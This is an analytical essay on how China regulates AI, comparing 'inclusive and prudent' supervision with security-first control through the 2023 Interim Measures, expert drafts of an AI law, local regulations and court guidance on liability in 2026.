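# Should China regulate AI through "inclusive and prudent" supervision or security-first control?

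## How "inclusive and prudent" supervision entered China's AI rules

Inclusive and prudent supervision (包容审慎监管) is an official principle of Chinese economic regulation under which regulators should leave new industries room to develop while guarding against serious risk. The government developed it in 2016 and 2017 with ride-hailing and shared bicycles in mind. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August, extended the principle to systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

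Chinese scholars, officials and companies disagree about what the principle requires of regulators. Some read it as tolerance of error. They think a young company that makes a small mistake and fixes it quickly should get guidance or a warning, and perhaps no penalty for a first minor violation. Others favour security-first control, which puts safety, content control and clear accountability ahead of growth. Official texts endorse both development and security, often in the same sentence, so the dispute is over which should take priority when they conflict, as when a commercially promising chatbot occasionally produces politically forbidden text.

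### The phrase before AI

The principle arose because new businesses kept appearing in forms that existing rules made illegal. Liu (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a law-journal article on the principle, recounts the case of Chen Chao, a driver in the city of Jinan who carried passengers through a ride-hailing app. The local transport authority fined Chen 20,000 yuan for running a taxi without a licence. The appeal court agreed that Chen had broken the rules but cancelled the penalty. It reasoned that when something new meets a social need, any judgement of its harm should consider public feeling as well as the law.

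According to Liu, the idea first appeared in May 2016, in a work plan of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the plan, officials who could not yet judge a new internet or sharing-economy business could monitor it first and let it develop, but they had to tighten supervision where the potential risk was large. The full phrase followed in January 2017, in an opinion on new drivers of economic growth from the General Office of the State Council (2017). The office wrote that management rules in some sectors no longer fitted how the economy was developing.

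That June, Premier Li Keqiang gave the best-known illustration of the phrase. According to the government's own report, *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017), he told a State Council meeting that the messaging app WeChat could not have succeeded under old-fashioned regulation. He also said that inclusiveness did not mean leaving the market alone and that effective supervision was "more important than ever", so his speech already contained both sides of the later argument.

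The legal wording dates from Article 55 of the State Council's 2019 *优化营商环境条例* (Regulations on Optimizing the Business Environment), which took effect on 1 January 2020. The article requires governments and their departments to apply inclusive and prudent supervision to new technologies, industries, business forms and models, and to write rules that suit the nature of each. They must leave ample room for development while ensuring quality and safety, and they may not simply ban these innovations or leave them unregulated.

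Liu argues that Article 55 turned a policy slogan into a legal concept, though an indeterminate one. Nobody has an objective test for whether the room is "ample", and two authorities can treat the same violation quite differently. Liu gives examples of regulators being too lenient and too strict. They were lenient with online peer-to-peer lending from 2007, when the first Chinese platform opened, until a wave of collapses in 2018 cost investors heavily. In 2017, seven agencies stopped all initial coin offerings, which raise money by selling digital tokens, while Germany, the United States and Singapore regulated them by type. Article 55 rules out both a reflexive ban and no regulation at all, but leaves officials to decide what to do between those extremes.

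### Crackdown and return

From late 2020, it became clear that the phrase "inclusive and prudent" does little to bind regulators. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a study of the balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules, says that competition law hardly touched the big internet platforms in the earlier years. Then the official slogan changed to strengthening anti-monopoly work and preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". During 2021, regulators brought competition cases against Alibaba, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that Xi Jinping personally decided to cancel the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company with ties to Alibaba, after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma had criticized the government.

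Yet the phrase stayed in official documents throughout. Liu lists a Communist Party plan for the rule of law from January 2021, the five-year plan that the legislature approved that March, and rules on online trading that took effect in May. The leadership had set the principle aside in practice without repealing it, so a company that followed only the official texts would not have noticed the change. Anyone who relies on the same phrase in an AI rule has to take that into account.

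In spring 2022, with share prices down and strict COVID controls holding back the economy, the authorities announced that they would end the special campaign against the platforms and return to "normalized" supervision. Kawashima's case counts show that competition cases against platforms became rare again. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, for an environment that favours innovation, and for attention to risk. On 12 July Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies, which *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) called a "booster shot" for the industry. The Interim Measures came out the next day.

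Kawashima explains these swings as a contest inside the party between a camp that puts growth and technology first and a camp of financial regulators and propaganda officials that puts order first. This explanation fits the sequence of events well, but it is a hypothesis, and Kawashima's diagrams of the contest from 2020 onward have question marks in their titles.

### Who writes the rules

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes and include the 2019 business-environment text. Ministries and agencies issue department rules, which rank lower still. The Interim Measures are a department rule, which is binding but is not a law, as The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* points out.

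A department rule can be issued within months, while a statute usually takes years. But department rules are weaker, because they rely on statutes for most of their penalties, and under the 2019 regulations a company that thinks a department rule contradicts a statute may ask the State Council in writing to review it. China had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, so much of its AI regulation still consists of department rules.

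The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written most of China's AI rules. It dates from 2014, and Kawashima describes it as the government-side arm of the party's propaganda apparatus, whose main task is managing online opinion. Sheehan likewise says it exists to control online content. The CAC usually drafts a rule alone, then has other ministries sign the final version, which wins their support and helps with enforcement.

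Several of those ministries have a different job. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industry and an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. For them, a weak AI sector is itself a failure. The Ministry of Public Security, which also signs AI rules, is the police ministry and isn't responsible for developing the sector.

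### From the April draft to the July text

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in its own name and invited comments until 10 May. Sheehan, writing before the final version came out, judged that a chatbot might be unable to meet the draft's requirement for "true and accurate" training data and output. A CAC meeting adopted the measures on 23 May, six weeks after the draft appeared, and six other agencies agreed to them, according to the promulgation order at the head of the official text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The order is dated 10 July.

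Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the two versions side by side. These are the main differences.

| Matter | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Using the technology to serve the public; research and internal use fall outside |
| Training data | The provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | The provider must take effective measures to increase them |
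| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and within three months retrain the model so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report to the authorities |
| User identity | The provider must ask users for their real identity | No such clause; the provider signs a service agreement with registered users |
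| Fines where no statute sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct | No fine; warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspension remain |
| Issuing agencies | One | Seven |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most. Language models generate plausible text and sometimes state falsehoods confidently, a fault engineers call hallucination. Kawashima notes that a strict reading of the draft would have allowed no hallucination at launch. The final text instead requires companies to make an effort to be accurate, which they can demonstrate.

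Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, expected the scope exemption to bring real relief to laboratories and to firms that use AI only to speed up their own work. But once a company serves the public, the duties on training data also cover how it built its model. The draft required lawful sources for data, and the final text extends that requirement to the underlying foundation model.

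The final rules also loosened the clause on forbidden output in one way and tightened it in another. They dropped the three-month deadline, which would have forced companies to retrain outside their normal development cycle. The China Project thought this burden would be especially heavy for open-source developers. The final rules replaced the deadline with a new duty to report unlawful content to the authorities.

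Commentators disagree about the effect of deleting the identity check. Jia and Wang concluded that people could now, at least technically, use these services anonymously. Kawashima doubts that much changed, because the Cybersecurity Law also has an identity requirement, and Duan and colleagues warn that other rules on internet services may still impose one. The second view looks stronger, since the deleted clause itself had pointed to the Cybersecurity Law. The deleted fine had applied only where no statute set a penalty, so a breach of the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law carries the same penalties as before.

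The phrase appears in Article 3, which had no counterpart in the draft. Under it, the state gives equal weight to development and security, combines the promotion of innovation with governance according to law, and applies "inclusive and prudent" supervision to generative AI services. This supervision is also "categorized and tiered" (分类分级), meaning that its strictness depends on the type of service and its level of risk. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the translation in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, uses "tolerant and cautious" instead. Article 3 contains no rule for cases in which development and security conflict, and Article 16 leaves the ministries to work out the categories and tiers later. The revision of Article 1 also reflects both aims, adding the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the legal basis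 of the rules and national security to their purposes.

The security duties that survived are considerable:

- Under Article 4, providers and users must uphold the "core socialist values", a party list that runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendliness. They may not generate content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.
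- Article 9 makes the provider answerable as a producer of online content, so a company cannot present itself as a mere carrier of what its model writes.
- Article 17 requires a security assessment and the filing (备案) of algorithms, a form of registration with the CAC, from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".
- Article 20, a new clause, tells the CAC to have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules.

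Even here the drafters relaxed some requirements. The April draft required every provider to complete an assessment before launch, and Jia and Wang note that the final version dropped the word "before". The draft also banned content that might disturb economic or social order, which could cover almost anything. The final version ties prohibited content to what existing laws already forbid. Kawashima considers this more predictable, but the gain is modest because the list includes harm to the nation's image. Later technical requirements made content control more exact. A standards document from February 2024 bars developers from training on a data source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful information.

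Comparing the two lists suggests a partial answer to which rules regulators will relax. The duties they dropped or weakened were mostly ones that engineers could not meet or that required time and paperwork from companies. Political control over what a public chatbot may produce remained almost intact.

### Who pressed for the changes

About two weeks after the draft appeared, Renmin University in Beijing held a conference on regulating generative AI, and Kawashima quotes two speakers who criticised the draft. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, said that the accuracy requirement clashed with the way the technology works, and that early supervision should concentrate on unlawful uses. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the industry ministry's think tank, objected on much the same grounds to a blanket requirement for truthful data and output. The final text loosened both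 requirements they criticised. Sheehan also reported that scholars, companies and policymakers actively debated that summer how to keep content controls without stifling a young industry, and that companies lobbied as part of the debate.

In the official questions and answers on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials gave implementing Xi's instructions and the party leadership's decisions as their first reason, and they quoted the Politburo's April sentence on general-purpose AI. This shows whose authority they wanted to claim, but not whether the sentence changed any particular clause. Kawashima thinks it very likely guided the revision, based on the timing.

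Beyond this, the accounts rest on inference. Duan and colleagues write that the regulators absorbed a wide range of public comments, but do not trace any clause to a particular comment. The China Project says that softer wording "likely" resulted from consultation with industry. Kawashima presumes strong opposition from developers and other ministries, and suggests that the armed forces, which have an interest in military AI, may also have sided with the promoters of innovation. No document cited in the study directly supports the suggestion about the armed forces. Li Qiang met the internet companies seven weeks after the CAC adopted its version, so the meeting can hardly have shaped that text.

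The seven signatures in July 2023 were partly routine, since the CAC had also brought in co-signers for its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Kawashima treats the signatures as support for the view that other ministries forced the CAC to retreat, and The China Project saw the science ministry as a counterweight to the CAC. The signatures of the planning commission and the science ministry are better evidence, because neither had signed the two earlier rules. They show that the development side had a formal say by July 2023, but not which clauses it changed.

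## The case for tolerating early mistakes

The Interim Measures promised inclusive and prudent supervision but left open what regulators should do when a company makes a mistake. In July 2026 Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told the newspaper Legal Daily that the law should leave room for error (Chen, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, 2026). Zhi asked for a mechanism to tolerate and correct mistakes, and for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, similarly said that once the law has set a safety bottom line, it can leave industry "moderate" room for trial and error.

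Both scholars would change how regulators treat companies that are still experimenting, but neither wants to abolish the existing controls. Zhi would move algorithm filing and safety assessment from department rules into higher-ranking law to give them more authority. Dai wants room for error to come with safeguards for society, so that the public keeps its trust in the technology.

### Why supporters want room for error

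One argument rests on a dilemma about timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. Society can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that it is hard to change. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境?* (2025), a Chinese journal article, applies this to generative AI, arguing that rule-making is slower than model development and that the usual tools fail to predict new risks. The accuracy rule in the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures is a good example.

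But Collingridge's dilemma also holds that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. That counts against simply waiting, as the collapse of peer-to-peer lending showed. The dilemma supports only trials small enough to stop. The journal article accordingly makes experiment and error tolerance just one of four parts of its scheme, alongside clear duties, public participation, and review and oversight.

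Supporters also argue that heavy regulatory duties burden small firms most. A safety assessment requires staff time and legal advice before a service earns any revenue, and a large company can spread that cost over many products. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (16 October 2026) lists three complaints from companies: duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and a heavy burden on small and medium-sized firms.

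Companies that ask for lighter rules stand to benefit from them. Baidu's vice-president Wu Mengyi criticised the April 2023 draft the month after Baidu unveiled a chatbot to which the accuracy rule would have applied. But a firm that has already completed its filing may not mind if the procedure slows down the next entrant, so a complaint on behalf of small firms is more convincing when it comes from small firms.

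The argument has two weaknesses even if the complaints are accurate. First, a small firm can build its chatbot on another company's model and reach a very large audience, so a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Second, waiving penalties doesn't reduce the cost of complying. A company that objects to filing the same papers with several authorities needs fewer procedures, which is a separate reform.

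The third argument is that failing to develop AI is itself a security risk. Shen Weixing, who directs Tsinghua University's institute on AI and the rule of law, said in September 2026 that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). Xu and Zhang make a related point in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024). They want lawmakers to set a clear safety bottom line so that "over-securitization", the habit of treating everything as a security question, does not damage industrial innovation.

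Shen's remark is less of a plea for deregulation than it sounds. According to CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen was defending new guidance from the Supreme People's Court on AI disputes, and compared rules to a seat belt that lets an industry go faster. The remark also doesn't help a regulator choose which duty to relax. Someone can believe that falling behind the United States would endanger China and still think that a filing requirement barely slows anyone down. To settle that, supporters would have to go beyond slogans about development and show how much particular rules slow companies down.

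### Not penalizing first violations

General Chinese law already contains a concrete form of tolerance. The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, applies to penalties from any government authority, including the CAC. Its Article 33 sets out three situations in which a violator may escape punishment:

- If the violation is minor, the violator corrects it promptly and it has caused no harmful consequences, the authority must not impose a penalty.
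- If it is a first violation, the harm is slight and the violator corrects it promptly, the authority may decide not to impose a penalty. This is the rule that Chinese officials call not penalizing first violations (首违不罚).
- If the violator has enough evidence to prove that it was not at fault, the authority must not impose a penalty, unless another statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

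Under the second rule, an authority "may" waive the penalty, so a company can meet all three conditions and still be penalized. If the company's violation was minor and it can show that it caused no harm at all, the first rule requires the authority to waive the penalty. An authority that waives a penalty must still "educate" the violator, which in practice can mean a talk or a written reminder.

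The second rule excludes repeat violations, violations that caused more than slight harm, and companies that delay the correction. A waiver also does not protect a company from a lawsuit by someone it has injured, or from prosecution if the conduct was a crime. Article 33 does not explicitly exclude content violations, but an official has to judge whether the harm was slight, and is unlikely to decide that it was if a chatbot produced politically forbidden text.

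Two newer instruments leave the waiver in place for internet regulation. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, refers regulators to the Administrative Penalty Law when a violator qualifies for a lighter penalty or none. The CAC's 2025 rules on penalty discretion guide its offices in choosing a penalty, but they cannot remove the waiver because department rules rank below the statute.

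Suppose a ten-person company releases a chatbot to the public without filing it. A month later the local CAC office contacts the company, which takes the chatbot offline, carries out the security assessment and submits its paperwork.

The office would first have to decide whether the company had a duty to file. The Interim Measures require filing only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people. A chatbot that will discuss anything probably qualifies, while one that only explains washing-machine manuals may not. If the duty applied, the office would check the company's record and look for harm. If it found no earlier violation, complaints or forbidden output, the company could argue that the first rule applies and the office must waive the penalty. The office could reply that an unassessed service open to everyone is not a minor matter, whatever it produced. They could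 also dispute whether the correction was prompt, because Article 33 does not specify whether a company must act before the regulator notices.

Even the form of the first contact matters. A formal warning, though light, is a penalty under Article 9 of the Administrative Penalty Law, so a company that receives one will have a harder time claiming a first violation later. A phone call or an informal meeting does not have this effect.

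The waiver might also be worth less to this company than it seems. The Interim Measures contain no fine of their own, so if no other law applies, the waiver may spare the company only a warning or public criticism. The company could lose more from having its chatbot offline for weeks or months while the filing goes through, so faster filing would help such a company more than waiving the penalty.

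### Three expert drafts of an AI law

Scholars have tried to include tolerance for early mistakes in drafts of a comprehensive AI law. The drafts have no legal force, but they show in detail how much control even supporters of leniency would keep.

Two expert drafts of a Chinese AI law adopt inclusive and prudent supervision as a principle. A CASS research group published the first, the Model Law, in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English version. The principle is in Article 3. Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, most of them law professors, released the second, known as the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024. It includes the principle in Article 4, and its articles are in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

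| Matter | CASS Model Law, 2023 | Scholars' Draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest category | Products on a "negative list" need a permit (Arts. 23–24) | "Critical AI" has extra security duties (Arts. 50–57) |
| Other services | File within ten working days after launch (Art. 44) | Assess safety risks before launch (Art. 42); register only if another law requires it (Art. 53) |
| Company fine for an ordinary violation | Only if the company refuses to correct it; up to 1 million yuan (Art. 61) | The same (Art. 82) |
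| Highest fine in serious cases | 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5 percent (Art. 82) |
| Trials under relaxed rules | Sandbox with reduced liability (Art. 56) | Supervised pilot with liability relief (Art. 66) |
| Lawsuits over damage | A developer or provider that neglected its duties must prove it was not at fault (Art. 66) | Only providers of critical AI must prove this (Art. 85) |

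The Model Law is both stricter and more forgiving than the rules now in force. Its permit system covers research as well as public services, whereas the Interim Measures exempt research. An applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must show that it has safety staff, an ethics review system and emergency plans (Article 25). The regulator has 45 days to decide once the application is complete, and may take ten more (Article 27). The Model Law leaves a new national AI office to decide which products belong on the negative list, so it is unclear from the text how many companies would need a permit. Article 14 also keeps the political limits on content, including the ban on harming the nation's image.

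Of the three drafts, the Model Law most clearly tolerates mistakes by companies outside the negative list. Under Article 55, the national AI office would have to list minor violations that authorities will not penalise, and authorities would rely on criticism, guidance and meetings instead. This goes further than Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law because companies could see in advance which violations would go unpenalised. The ten-person company would have ten working days after launch to file, and if it missed the deadline and then corrected the violation, it would ordinarily pay no fine. A company that launched a product on the negative list without a permit would face a fine of up to 4 percent of its revenue under Article 63, with no grace period.

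Article 69 is even more lenient, perhaps too much so. It would class a company's violation as minor and exempt it from punishment if the company then built a compliance system that passed an evaluation. The article does not limit this exemption to first violations or slight harm. A large company with a good legal department could make better use of it than a small one, even though supporters defend the policy as a way to help small firms.

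MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0 of the Model Law, published in April 2024, kept a negative list and combined it with record-keeping. The drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company.

The Scholars' Draft drops the general permit system and concentrates on critical AI. This category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use (Article 50). Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security department, assess risks every year and prepare for emergencies. Regulators would inspect at random (Article 62). All providers, including those whose AI is not critical, must take measures to prevent prohibited content and report it when it appears (Article 47).

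Its leniency depends more on the company's conduct. Under Article 93, authorities may reduce or waive penalties for a company that has an effective compliance system, cooperates with the investigation and corrects the violation. Article 83 requires them to consider the company's size and market share, which addresses the concern about small firms. Article 95 is the most lenient, exempting free and open-source AI from the law altogether. This leaves a gap, because an open model could be large enough to count as critical AI under Article 50 and still be exempt from every duty that status carries.

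Both drafts would relax liability inside their trials, which is meant to improve on Europe's approach. In *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* (2024), Zhang Guangwei finds that the sandboxes in the European Union's AI Act make it easier for small firms to enter the market, but lack grounds for reducing a participant's liability when it injures someone. Reducing that liability would encourage companies to join, but it would leave open who compensates the injured person. Neither Chinese draft settles this in its sandbox article.

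Zhejiang University launched the third draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News reported in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that the drafters cut it from 174 articles to 99 over about six months and visited more than 20 companies, including leading internet firms. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, said that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it judges and what task people give it. The draft therefore grades each separately, with four levels for ability to act, four for reliability and three for the impact of the task.

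Sun's example was medical imaging. A system that analyses many scans quickly may still reason poorly about rare and difficult diseases, so a hospital should not give it those cases. Sun would move a poorly performing system to simpler work instead of scrapping it. This tolerance differs from waiving a fine, because the regulator lets the system stay in use but takes away the task it cannot handle.

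The scholars Caixin interviewed said the Zhejiang draft responds to the companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and excessive procedures. Its grading scheme is meant to give a common basis for supervision, market entry and liability, which could spare companies from proving the same thing several times. But the draft also requires a company to assess a specific version for a specific use, and to reassess it when the system or the task changes. That could become a new burden for a small firm that updates its model every few weeks. Sun acknowledged that the drafters still have to work out how to test a system's reliability and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

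The Zhejiang draft also bans some uses, whatever the impact of the task. It presumes a high impact wherever AI affects health, personal freedom, education, employment, policing or public safety, or significantly affects large numbers of people. A popular chatbot might meet the last condition even if each conversation is harmless.

The drafters do not present leniency as the purpose of an AI law. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui of CASS all contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a journal symposium that opens by stating that the law's core aim is to give safety and development equal weight. The journal's editors noted that scholars still disagreed considerably about the law's aims and specific rules.

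### Local experiments

Some cities had adopted tolerance clauses before any of these drafts appeared. Shanghai's 2022 regulation on the AI industry allows city departments to list minor violations that they will not penalise, and to respond with criticism, guidance and meetings instead. The Model Law's Article 55 follows nearly the same formula a year later. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation instead allows companies to test low-risk AI products for which China has no standard yet, as long as the products meet advanced international standards.

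Both cities already distinguished between levels of risk. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) explains that they required advance assessment for high-risk uses, and disclosure followed by checks for the rest. Wen Yuheng, a scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine that legislators in 2022, when the public had not yet heard of large language models, mainly wanted to help the industry get established.

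The local drafts of 2026 still have "promotion" in their titles, but their safety duties are more specific. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun formal deliberation by October, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. The drafts combine safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts would require providers of generative AI to prevent unlawful output, review content and prepare for emergencies. Jiangsu's would also require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as medicine, finance and justice when an affected person asks.

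Hangzhou, where many AI companies are based, combines the two approaches most visibly. According to Huang's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026), the city's economic planning agency proposed an exemption from liability for open-source data and a more flexible approach to copyrighted training material. The same draft requires algorithm suppliers to evaluate the fairness of their algorithms and explain the algorithms' basic principles and limits to users. Hangzhou and Nanjing would both allow limited trials of new technologies whose risks are uncertain. The Zhejiang University team worked on its national draft while studying two draft regulations for Hangzhou, so similarities between the national and Hangzhou drafts are weak evidence of a wider consensus.

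"Error tolerance" also has another meaning in these local texts. In the Nanjing, Xiamen and Hangzhou drafts, it applies to industrial investment funds, so that a fund can back a young AI company that later fails. That helps a start-up raise money but does not protect it when its chatbot breaks the rules.

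## The case for putting security and accountability first

People who favour security-first control doubt that companies' early mistakes with AI will be small and reversible, which is the assumption behind tolerating them. Their reasons differ. The party leadership and the Ministry of State Security worry most about political stability and foreign interference. Law professors, lawyers and some legislators are concerned about people whom AI products injure or defame. Technical specialists, and increasingly the leadership too, fear that advanced systems will act outside the limits people set. These concerns require different rules. For example, a filter for forbidden text does not help someone whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal.

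### The official commitments

At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the party's Central Committee committed the state to creating an AI safety supervision system, but left the system's powers and strictness to be decided later. The same decision also treated AI as an industry to build up. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025), in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, a study of how to regulate generative AI, quote a passage that lists AI among the strategic industries whose policies and governance the state should improve.

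Xi Jinping was more specific at a Politburo study session in April 2025, calling for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The Supreme People's Court quotes the passage in the announcement of its guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Xi's words commit the state to detecting and responding to danger, but leave open what a regulator should do when a safety check would delay a useful product.

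The amended Cybersecurity Law put part of this into statute. Under Article 20, in David Cowhig's English translation (2026), the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The same sentence commits it to supporting research on algorithms and building up training data and computing power. Because the state is the subject of every verb, the sentence gives regulators a mandate but imposes no new duty on companies. Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, reads it as treating AI as more than a danger to contain, but still subject to regulation.

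The security agencies went further in 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, told a press conference that AI faced five kinds of security risk (Jiemian, 2026). That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an article in the CAC's magazine that called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", in Cowhig's translation (2026). According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, and faster legislation on research, development, application and oversight. A law that covered research would apply to work that the Interim Measures exempt. But Chen was making requests in a magazine, and his ministry was not among the seven agencies that issued the Interim Measures.

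Calling security a "baseline" suggests that a company must meet it before anything else counts, so a commercial benefit cannot make up for a security failure. Once the company has met it, development can take priority. Supporters of leniency such as Dai Xin also accept a safety bottom line, so the two sides disagree about how high it should be.

### Political and content security

More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, according to a summary of Chen's article on the financial site JRJ (2026). The article lists six risks and puts political security first. Chen warns that hostile forces can use faked video, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk.

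One argument for controlling content in advance is that a convincing fake can reach millions of people before anyone orders its removal, and a fine six months later does not undo its effect on them. The rule on not penalizing first violations also fits such cases poorly, because even a first violation may do serious harm.

The rest of Chen's list gives weaker support for strict control of Chinese AI companies. Chen describes American models that make hacking easier, foreign spies who collect data with AI, Chinese users who paste sensitive information into foreign products, and the use of AI in war. A slower filing process for Chinese start-ups would do little about any of these. Chen also complains that other countries restrict China's access to advanced technology, which is a reason to develop faster at home. Only the risk to social governance mainly concerns how ordinary AI products work.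 It covers opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions.

Another difficulty is that "political security" is a broad term. Chen names threats to the country's political system and ideology, which could cover criticism of the party as well as forged videos. A reader who wants protection from forgeries may see no reason to suppress criticism, but the same content controls serve both purposes.

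### Accountability for harm to people

In August 2025 a prosecutor in Shanghai's Xuhui district found that a company's image model would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes if a user asked. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) uses the case to discuss whether a company can still plead "technical neutrality". Internet platforms used this defence in their early years, arguing that they only supplied a tool and had no real control over what people did with it.

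Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that generative AI removes the basis for this defence. A developer chooses the training data, designs the model and decides how to filter its output. Pan considers these choices "substantive participation" in producing the content. He concludes that courts cannot simply carry over the "safe harbour" rule, which protects a platform that removes unlawful material after being notified. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, would assign responsibility according to who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could have foreseen the infringement.

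Li Shiliang, a deputy to the National People's Congress who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told the newspaper that curbing current abuses requires holding AI developers and controllers more strictly liable. Li also thinks China will need a comprehensive AI law in the long run.

Pan's argument is strong against a company that denies all responsibility, but it does not by itself justify liability for every bad answer. Although choosing data and filters gives a developer control over how often a model defames people, the developer cannot foresee which person it will defame next. The argument therefore supports a duty to design carefully and to fix known faults. The Shanghai case also shows how easily accountability merges with content control, since the prosecutor was concerned with the image of the armed forces and not an injury to a particular person.

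Accountability also requires someone to trace what happened. Rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its file data. Zheng Fei, who studies evidence law, told Procuratorate Daily that such labels turn legal fault from an abstract idea into something people can verify. The newspaper cites a university team that worked on tracing one cross-border fake news story and said tracing time had fallen from an average of 72 hours to 12. One case is weak evidence, and the newspaper adds that many AI-made videos and posts still carry no label.

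Vague rules are another obstacle. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian warn that when regulatory boundaries are unclear, technology companies can exploit the gaps and even shape the rules. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example, but they also sharply criticise China's Interim Measures. Because the measures do not divide duties clearly among agencies, the two scholars expect officials to rush to handle easy problems and hesitate over hard ones. A promise to be "inclusive and prudent" could then excuse inaction, although they do not draw that conclusion and favour inclusive and prudent supervision. They also warn that agencies may exaggerate risks to expand their own power, so clearer duties would restrain overzealous regulators as well as prompt passive ones to act.

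### The Supreme People's Court's reply

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance for judges in AI disputes. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told CCTV News that the most contested issue in the drafting was whether rules would hold back innovation. In the guidance, the court adopts an "inclusive and prudent" attitude and promises an environment that tolerates failure. It also tells judges to punish people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes.

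Under Article 3, a person or company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter standard. To judge fault, a court considers how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, how much risk it carried, and what its developer or provider did and could have done to prevent harm. In *规则转译*, a commentary on the opinion, Sun Haoliang (2026) explains that AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, comes under product liability instead, where the court asks whether the product was defective. Sun's reason is that generative AI mostly produces information and does not injure people directly. This reasoning is less convincing when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose.

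Article 7 covers model-generated text or images that damage someone's reputation or privacy. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a schoolteacher was convicted of fraud. The teacher must notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to take necessary measures in time, such as stopping the false output, it is liable for the damage. A user who maliciously tricks a model into producing such content is liable too.

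In a Beijing News commentary, Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended this rule by saying that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or check every output but can act once it knows of a problem.

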